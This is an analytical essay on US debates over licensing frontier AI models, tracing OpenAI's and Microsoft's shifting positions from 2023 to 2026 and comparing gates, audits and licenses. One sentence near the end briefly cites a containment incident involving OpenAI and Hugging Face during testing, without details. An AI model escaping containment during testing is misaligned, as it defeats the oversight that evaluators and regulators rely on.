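In October 2023 Politico described a second channel of influence in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy, a funder financed mainly by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of technology experts in congressional offices and federal agencies, as a 1970 law allows. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and gives particular attention to threats to human survival.

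One Horizon fellow worked for Blumenthal and had come to Congress directly from OpenAI. Others worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who helped Schumer lead the work on AI legislation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy also had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that Open Philanthropy's experts would help entrench leading companies by promoting a licensing requirement.

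Those named in the report replied as follows:

- **Horizon.** Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the program pursued no particular policy, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and did not direct fellows to particular offices.
- **Open Philanthropy.** Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that the 2017 grant had paid for safety work and was not an investment.
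- **Blumenthal's office.** A spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan, but said that the senator made his own decisions and put consumers ahead of industry.
- **The other Senate offices.** Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said that its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology. Rounds's office did not respond.

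The Chronicle of Philanthropy described Horizon more favorably, as an attempt to supply the technical knowledge that government lacked. The two accounts are compatible. Zwetsloot said offices needed expert staff so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower them, and an office without its own experts depends heavily on whoever provides them.

A fellow in Blumenthal's office could have influenced the framework, but nobody has shown that the fellow wrote any of it. A framework shaped by a former OpenAI employee for OpenAI's benefit would probably not have named GPT-4 as a model that needed a license, let people sue AI companies, or included facial recognition. The fellow could still have introduced the general idea. Blumenthal's office could have settled the question by describing the fellow's work.

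The best evidence of an outside push for licensing is an email that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, sent to several people in a network of policy groups on 19 April 2023. It contained a detailed licensing proposal meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. Alstott wrote that he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff members of both parties. On the same day, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, called for licensing at a Senate hearing. Alstott asked the recipients to keep the document off the public internet. A RAND spokesman confirmed the email and explained that the proposal was not yet final.

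RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month for research on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. The spokesman said the money did not affect its recommendations. The proposal is evidence of an organized effort to persuade Congress, but not evidence that Open Philanthropy ordered that effort.

Staff in both parties had a written licensing plan almost four weeks before Altman testified, so Graham and other senators may have heard of the idea from their own offices. This timing is the detail in the report that best fits the idea that the plan influenced them. But Politico did not name the offices, and no senator has credited the plan. The plan also means that more design work existed in 2023 than the sketchy public proposals suggested, since some of it was circulating privately.

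Anthropic's case counts against the view that the network simply served the companies close to it. A senior Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, and in September Matheny joined the trust that helps govern the company. Yet its cofounder Jack Clark wrote in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Levine argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones, but other experts told Politico that the rules would have the opposite effect. An ideological commitment to preventing catastrophe explains the work of Matheny and Alstott at least as well as a wish to protect OpenAI does.

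### What an endorsement cost

When Altman and Smith endorsed a license in May, no member of Congress had published a bill to require one for frontier models. Neither man had to accept a threshold, a fee, a penalty or a regulator's power to refuse his company's next model. The cost to a company of endorsing a law depends partly on how likely the law is to pass. If a license would cost a developer $100 million a year and executives put the chance of enactment at 5 percent, the expected cost is $5 million a year:

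$100 million × 0.05 = $5 million

These figures are only illustrative, and the company could still lobby over the details before it had to bear any of the cost. The benefits, including Blumenthal's goodwill and a hundred conversations with lawmakers, came immediately.

Congress's record made enactment look unlikely. Coons pointed out at the hearing that industry had been asking for a data privacy law and Congress had not passed one. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) described Congress getting stuck in the same way on privacy, social media and, by then, AI. An executive who knew Congress's record in 2023 could ask for regulation with little concern that it would pass soon.

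Supporting licensing was also fairly easy for senators. Blumenthal and Hawley could endorse a license in a short outline without deciding which models would fail, how many inspectors to hire, or what to tell a company in their own states that had lost its license, and neither had to cast a vote. Their endorsement still carried some risk, since Hawley was proposing a new federal body and voters in his party mostly distrusted the government to regulate AI.

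Endorsing a license required little of a company, which made support possible but does not explain which companies gave it. Google and IBM could have endorsed a license just as easily, but both opposed a new AI regulator. OpenAI and Microsoft must therefore have had another reason, whether concern about later models, a hope of shaping the rules, or both. Their motives cannot be determined from the public statements of 2023, because a sincere supporter and a calculating one would have said much the same thing.

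At the close of the May hearing, Blumenthal said that many industries tell Congress they favor rules, "but not those rules", and turn out to dislike every rule proposed. He sensed that Altman's willingness to accept rules was genuine, but he had no specific rule to test it with.

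## What OpenAI and Microsoft did when binding rules came close, 2023 to 2026

On 24 May 2023, eight days after the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

### Europe, the White House and California

In June 2023 TIME magazine reported on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, using documents it had obtained from the European Commission. They included a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. Early drafts of the AI Act suggested that general-purpose systems should count as high risk, which would have placed heavy duties on their developers. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The text that the European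 Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the wording OpenAI had objected to. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that the draft law had changed a great deal since then, and that it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

The paper is weak evidence against Altman's sincerity in May 2023. OpenAI wrote it before releasing ChatGPT, and it concerned a model far less capable than those he wanted licensed. It does show that in 2022 OpenAI argued, much as IBM later did to the senators, that duties should depend on how a model is used. Altman's remark in London is better evidence, because he made it just after asking Congress to require licenses and it concerned obligations that were close to becoming law. But he presented it as a question of what was technically possible, and he withdrew it almost at once.

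In Washington, the Biden administration asked for promises. On 21 July 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft and five other companies agreed at the White House to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, protect unreleased weights, share information about risks, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The commitments left out nearly everything that would make a license binding:

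- They set no result that a model had to achieve in the tests.
- They gave no official the power to delay or refuse a release.
- They included no fine and no independent check on whether a company had kept its word.

A company could sign such a list as a first step toward licensing or as a substitute for it, so the signatures are very weak evidence of whether OpenAI or Microsoft was willing to be licensed.

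In 2024, California's Senate Bill 1047 was a harder test of the companies' support for regulation. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut its model down and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state attorney general could sue. But the developer would judge the risk first, and it would not need anyone's permission.

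On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Kwon argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He also wrote that rules for frontier models bear on national security, so they should come from the federal government rather than a patchwork of states. Wiener answered that he too would prefer a federal law but that Congress had not passed one, and that OpenAI had not criticized any particular provision. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

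This episode casts more doubt on how firmly OpenAI endorsed licensing than anything the company did in 2023. The bill's requirements were weaker than licensing, and they applied to the expensive future models that Altman had said he wanted to regulate. OpenAI could still claim to be consistent, since Altman had asked for a *federal* agency, but that defense would be stronger if the company had then pressed Congress for similar binding rules.

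### Altman drops the license in 2025

On 13 March 2025, in a filing to the new Trump administration, which was collecting ideas for a national AI plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Participating companies would share what they learned and give the government access to their models where appropriate. In return, they would get relief from state AI laws. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. Although OpenAI had earlier wanted Congress, rather than California, to regulate frontier models, it was now asking the federal government to displace state regulation without imposing mandatory safety rules of its own.

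Four weeks later, on 11 April, Altman publicly withdrew the licensing proposal. Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conference, reminded him on stage that he had recommended a safety agency that would license AI efforts and refuse some, and asked whether he still believed in it. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, Altman replied that he had "learned more about how the government works" and did not think it was "quite the right policy proposal".

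Anderson asked what the right one was. Altman said he still very much believed that the most advanced models needed external safety testing, so that people would know when a model was approaching a danger zone. He added that the companies themselves might put together the framework. A little later he returned to the subject unprompted and stressed that society needed rigorous tests and a way for everyone to understand what developers were releasing.

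He therefore still supported the tests, one of the three points he had given Senator Kennedy in 2023, and part of another, having outsiders check them. He no longer supported the licensing agency. He did not explain what he had learned about government, and Anderson moved on to another question.

Two other remarks from the same interview help explain why a license no longer suited OpenAI. Altman said the company learned to make systems safe by releasing them and collecting feedback while the stakes were relatively low. Requiring a license before release makes that harder, because the feedback arrives only after the licensing decision. He also announced that OpenAI would publish a very powerful open model, close to the frontier, though the company had never explained how a license would work for a model whose weights anyone could download.

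On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again, this time before the Commerce Committee at a hearing on competition with China. Brad Smith of Microsoft also testified. When the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked about the effect of a heavy-handed system of prior government approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He also said that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of it going too far.

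Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that Altman said little about AI safety, a subject he had raised dozens of times in 2023. Altman asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and told Cruz that the American lead over China was not a huge amount of time. Cruz had asked about a system he plainly disliked, and Altman strongly agreed with him, much as he had agreed with Graham's suggestion of a license two years earlier. Altman's answer to Anderson is more reliable evidence of his views, because Anderson openly asked whether he still held his old view and seemed to hope that he did.

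### Testing without permission

By June 2026 Altman had a more detailed alternative. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he spent a week in Washington asking lawmakers to pay for more AI testing at the Commerce Department, to hire scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, and to reject any requirement for federal approval before a model's release. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with his message, but it agrees with what he said publicly the year before.

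The distinction makes sense because a government laboratory with good staff can find a dangerous ability, warn the developer and alert other agencies without deciding which products may be sold. Such a laboratory would also give the government some of the expertise that Blumenthal had found missing in May 2023. But if the laboratory can only warn, the developer has to choose to act on the warning, and may be in too much of a hurry to do so.

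OpenAI published a policy paper the same week. Its announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), lists three parts: a national framework based on state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois; a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI); and a plan to prepare the rest of government for threats to security and public safety.

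The blueprint includes evaluations for severe risks, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", apparently a condition that developers would have to meet to sell to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements depend on evaluation methods and other groundwork that do not yet exist. Altman's promise to send Kennedy a list of tests ran into the same problem three years earlier.

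Meanwhile the government was gaining a kind of veto over model releases without any new law. An executive order that Trump signed a few days before Altman's visit asked companies to voluntarily give the government their models for up to 30 days of testing before full release. In mid-2026 OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organization, concluded that the episode had formalized government approval for the release of frontier models.

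The practice had no statute, published standard or appeal, so "formalized" is too strong a word for it. But OpenAI did wait for an answer before it released a model widely, as a license would have required, even though no law obliged it to. This doesn't show that OpenAI would support a license, and Altman evidently disliked the delay. By the middle of 2026, though, the company could no longer expect complete freedom to release models without a license. It might instead face informal approval on terms that officials could change from one model to the next, and a statute with known terms might have looked better than that.

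### What OpenAI asked for in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" national safety rules before it adjourned. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) listed common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, rules for reporting incidents, and shared measures of how much AI was speeding up AI research. The rules would apply to the few rich frontier laboratories and exempt startups. OpenAI had asked for a similar exemption in 2023.

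Lehane went further in that he wanted governments to set shared safety standards for when development itself should slow or stop. Such a standard could be the core of a licensing law if a public body had the power to apply it. He did not propose such a body or ask for a license.

Some reports described the request as stricter than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the legal requirements OpenAI wanted. Lehane mentioned such a gate only once, in a list of safeguards OpenAI had adopted for its model Astra. Staff had to test whether Astra behaved as intended before more people inside the company could use it. The gate was useful, but OpenAI had imposed it on itself and could remove it.

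Altman added another internal step a few days later. *Sam Altman* (Constantin 2026) reported that OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. Altman had supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the pace of frontier development, but did not think companies needed to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before they began. He welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. In 2023 he had told Hawley that models should meet safety standards before training, and nobody had asked what the evidence would be. A safety case is a good answer to that question, but the company reviewing it is OpenAI itself.

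### A gate, an audit and a license

In 2026, people in Washington used "evaluation gate," "audit" and "license" almost interchangeably, but the terms differ in who can stop a model. An evaluation gate is a point in development that a model may not pass until somebody has tested it and accepted the result. A law can create a gate, as SB 1047 would have by banning the release of unreasonably risky models, or a company can create one for itself. A license is a gate that a public body controls. An audit is a check by outsiders on whether the developer has followed a rule or its own plan, and it can take place once a year, long after a release.

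Suppose a developer tests a finished model on volunteers without scientific training. The model seems to help them with the early steps of making a nerve agent, but the trial is too small to be certain.

When a company sets its own conditions for releasing a model, its managers read the test result and decide. If their written policy requires them to stop, they can obey it or revise it. An auditor six months later checks whether they followed the policy. If it allowed release with extra safeguards and they added them, the company passes, even if a larger trial has since shown that the danger was real. Under a license, an uncertain result keeps the model off the market until the developer runs a larger trial or changes the model.

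Congress can also give officials an emergency power to stop a model. Like a licensing requirement, this lets the government say no, but the developer can go ahead unless an official steps in, and the official has to justify doing so.

| Measure | Who judges | What happens while the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own gate | The developer | The developer decides, under rules it can change |
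| Audit | An outside expert, who checks compliance | The model stays in use |
| Emergency order | A government official | The model stays in use unless the official orders a halt |
| License | A public body | The developer waits |

OpenAI has used the first of these, supported writing the second into law, partly endorsed a bill that included the third, and campaigned against the last.

### The FRONTIER Act

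On 15 September 2026, Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that OpenAI supported the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. This was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessments of developers' work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. CBS reported support for only "parts" of the bill.

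Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the original version. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes what it would have required in July. The bill applied to companies that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it sorted them by size:

- Every such company would publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks when it released the model.
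- A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, and undergo an independent audit every year.
- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would, in addition, hire an independent verification organization, which would assess its precautions continuously and could see unredacted records at any time.

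A developer with $8 billion in revenue and $6 billion in spending would therefore need the annual audit but not the permanent verifier, while OpenAI would almost certainly need both.

The outside auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the outside verifier judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. The summary defines "good enough" to mean that the precautions ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Gary Marcus had proposed a similar balance to the senators in 2023. This gives verifiers a standard to apply, which the Blumenthal–Hawley framework lacked, but two honest verifiers could easily disagree about how to weigh better medicines against a small chance of a pandemic.

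A verifier that found an *imminent* catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. It could not stop the model. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for 90 days at a time on a full written one. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The fine for disobeying could reach $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million over a 45-day order:

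$10 million × 45 = $450 million

The FRONTIER Act would require licenses for verifiers, which is sensible because an unqualified verifier would be worse than none. It would not require them for models, so a headline about "licensing" in the act could mislead a reader who remembers Altman's proposal.

The coverage rule, which is based on training compute, is the weakest part of the July text. The official in charge could raise the threshold but apparently not lower it. The developer of a model below the threshold would not even have to publish a report at release, however capable the model was. OpenAI supported the bill even though it had asked for rules based on capability.

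In return, the July bill offered the companies limits on state and federal power. It would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in the matters it covered, a provision aimed at the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would also have made the emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which might have made it harder for the government to hold back another model informally, as it had with GPT-5.6.

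Progress in Congress was slow. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee vote in September. He also wanted new rules on keeping models contained during testing, because of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

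By 4 December Trahan had revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version lets the government block dangerous models, relies on independent verifiers, and sets no binding federal safety standards. It no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte was still talking to Trahan but had not formally joined the new version, so the bill had lost its Republican sponsor for now, though CBS had called it bipartisan in September. The revised bill faces the same January deadline as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

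In September, OpenAI supported audits in a bill that would have replaced state rules with federal ones. It may not support them in a bill that would leave companies subject to both. In the meantime, audits may begin without a new law, since Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Microsoft after 2023

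Microsoft's later position is harder to establish than OpenAI's. In his written testimony of September 2023, Smith wrote that he supported the senators' framework because it would let Congress listen and learn before addressing every detail, and would be a foundation for further legislation. On this view, the gaps in the licensing clause were acceptable in a first step. Microsoft could also still object to almost any way of filling them.

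In February 2025 Microsoft published its next substantial document on dangerous capabilities, a Frontier Governance Framework that it had promised at an international summit in Seoul the year before. The framework commits the company to check whether its most capable models could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, help with serious cyberattacks, or operate with advanced autonomy. It also commits Microsoft to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot reduce sufficiently. These commitments partly define the capability threshold that Microsoft had left unspecified in its May 2023 plan. But Microsoft's own executives decide whether to proceed, and the framework gives the government no power to refuse a model.

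Smith testified beside Altman in May 2025, at the hearing where Altman rejected approval in advance. Altman was not necessarily speaking for Microsoft, and the two companies' interests had begun to diverge. Microsoft's conduct does not amount to a public withdrawal like the one Altman made at TED, but it does not show that Microsoft still wanted a license either. Microsoft could have kept its licensing policy, abandoned it, or stopped mentioning it, and a voluntary framework is compatible with all three. Its conduct therefore can't be used to test its endorsement in the way that OpenAI's can.

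### Three explanations of OpenAI's change

Altman says he changed his position because he came to understand government better. If so, we would expect him to keep supporting outside tests while losing confidence in an agency's judgment, and to try to make the government more competent. He did both, supporting outside tests at TED and asking Congress in June 2026 to pay for scientists. Fear of losing to China, which he had mentioned to Senator Welch in 2023, would have a similar effect, because a slow or clumsy agency does more harm when a rival is close behind.

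But the main facts about government were available in 2023, when Blumenthal told Altman that companies would run circles around an agency without money and expertise. Altman has not publicly said what he learned afterward. The March 2025 filing is also hard to explain by doubt about an agency's ability to judge models. That doubt is no reason to make the whole arrangement voluntary, since Congress could require an audit without asking any official to approve a product.

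A more generous explanation is that the license was always intended for later systems. Altman told Senator Hirono this in 2023, and what OpenAI wrote that June is consistent with it. If so, one would expect OpenAI to oppose strict rules for ordinary products but become more willing to accept them as models grow more dangerous. The events of September 2026 fit this fairly well. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills and now supported them because of the recent jump in capabilities.

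But SB 1047 was aimed at later systems, and OpenAI opposed it. Altman also told Anderson that a license was not the right proposal, rather than that it was too early for one. By June 2026 OpenAI's models were far beyond GPT-4, and he was still arguing against approval before release. If OpenAI meant licensing to begin only with a certain kind of model, it has not said which kind, or why Astra, which it treated with special caution, did not qualify. This explanation accounts for OpenAI's growing interest in binding rules but not for its rejection of licensing.

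Critics argue that OpenAI's position followed its political advantage. On this view, the company would endorse strict rules when senators wanted to hear it and no bill existed, oppose rules that were about to bind it, and favor rules that it could meet more easily than its rivals. The timing in 2025 supports them. Within three months of a change of government, OpenAI had asked for a voluntary system and Altman had dropped his licensing proposal, and no new discovery about model safety explains the timing. The Next Web points out that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on Lehane's list, whereas a smaller company would need a new department to comply. It also notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is using his own money, not the company's, to fund a political group that campaigns against state AI rules.

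This explanation has difficulties too. In September 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory rules even though Trump was dismissing the danger as a hoax. A critic can answer that the public was alarmed, partly because of OpenAI's own models, and that the company needed to be seen to act. That may be true, but an explanation that fits both opposition to rules one year and support for them the next is hard to prove wrong. The objection about small competitors is also weaker against a law that requires audits only of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

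Each explanation fits part of the record. OpenAI supported outside testing in every year that Altman spoke about it, which is hard to reconcile with pure opportunism. It supported a public body's power to refuse a model only in 2023, when no such power was close to becoming law, and political advantage explains that best. Growing capabilities probably affected what the company was willing to accept in 2026, when it moved from voluntary arrangements to mandatory ones. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman even called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

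OpenAI's response to a new bill could show which explanation is right. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing one. This is a federal license for models much more capable than GPT-4, proposed while the government is already reviewing releases informally. If OpenAI wanted licensing for later systems, it has little reason to oppose the bill in principle. If its objection is that officials lack the skill to judge models, it could support the bill on condition that Congress pays for the staff. Outright opposition would suggest that OpenAI had objected all along to the government's power to refuse a release.
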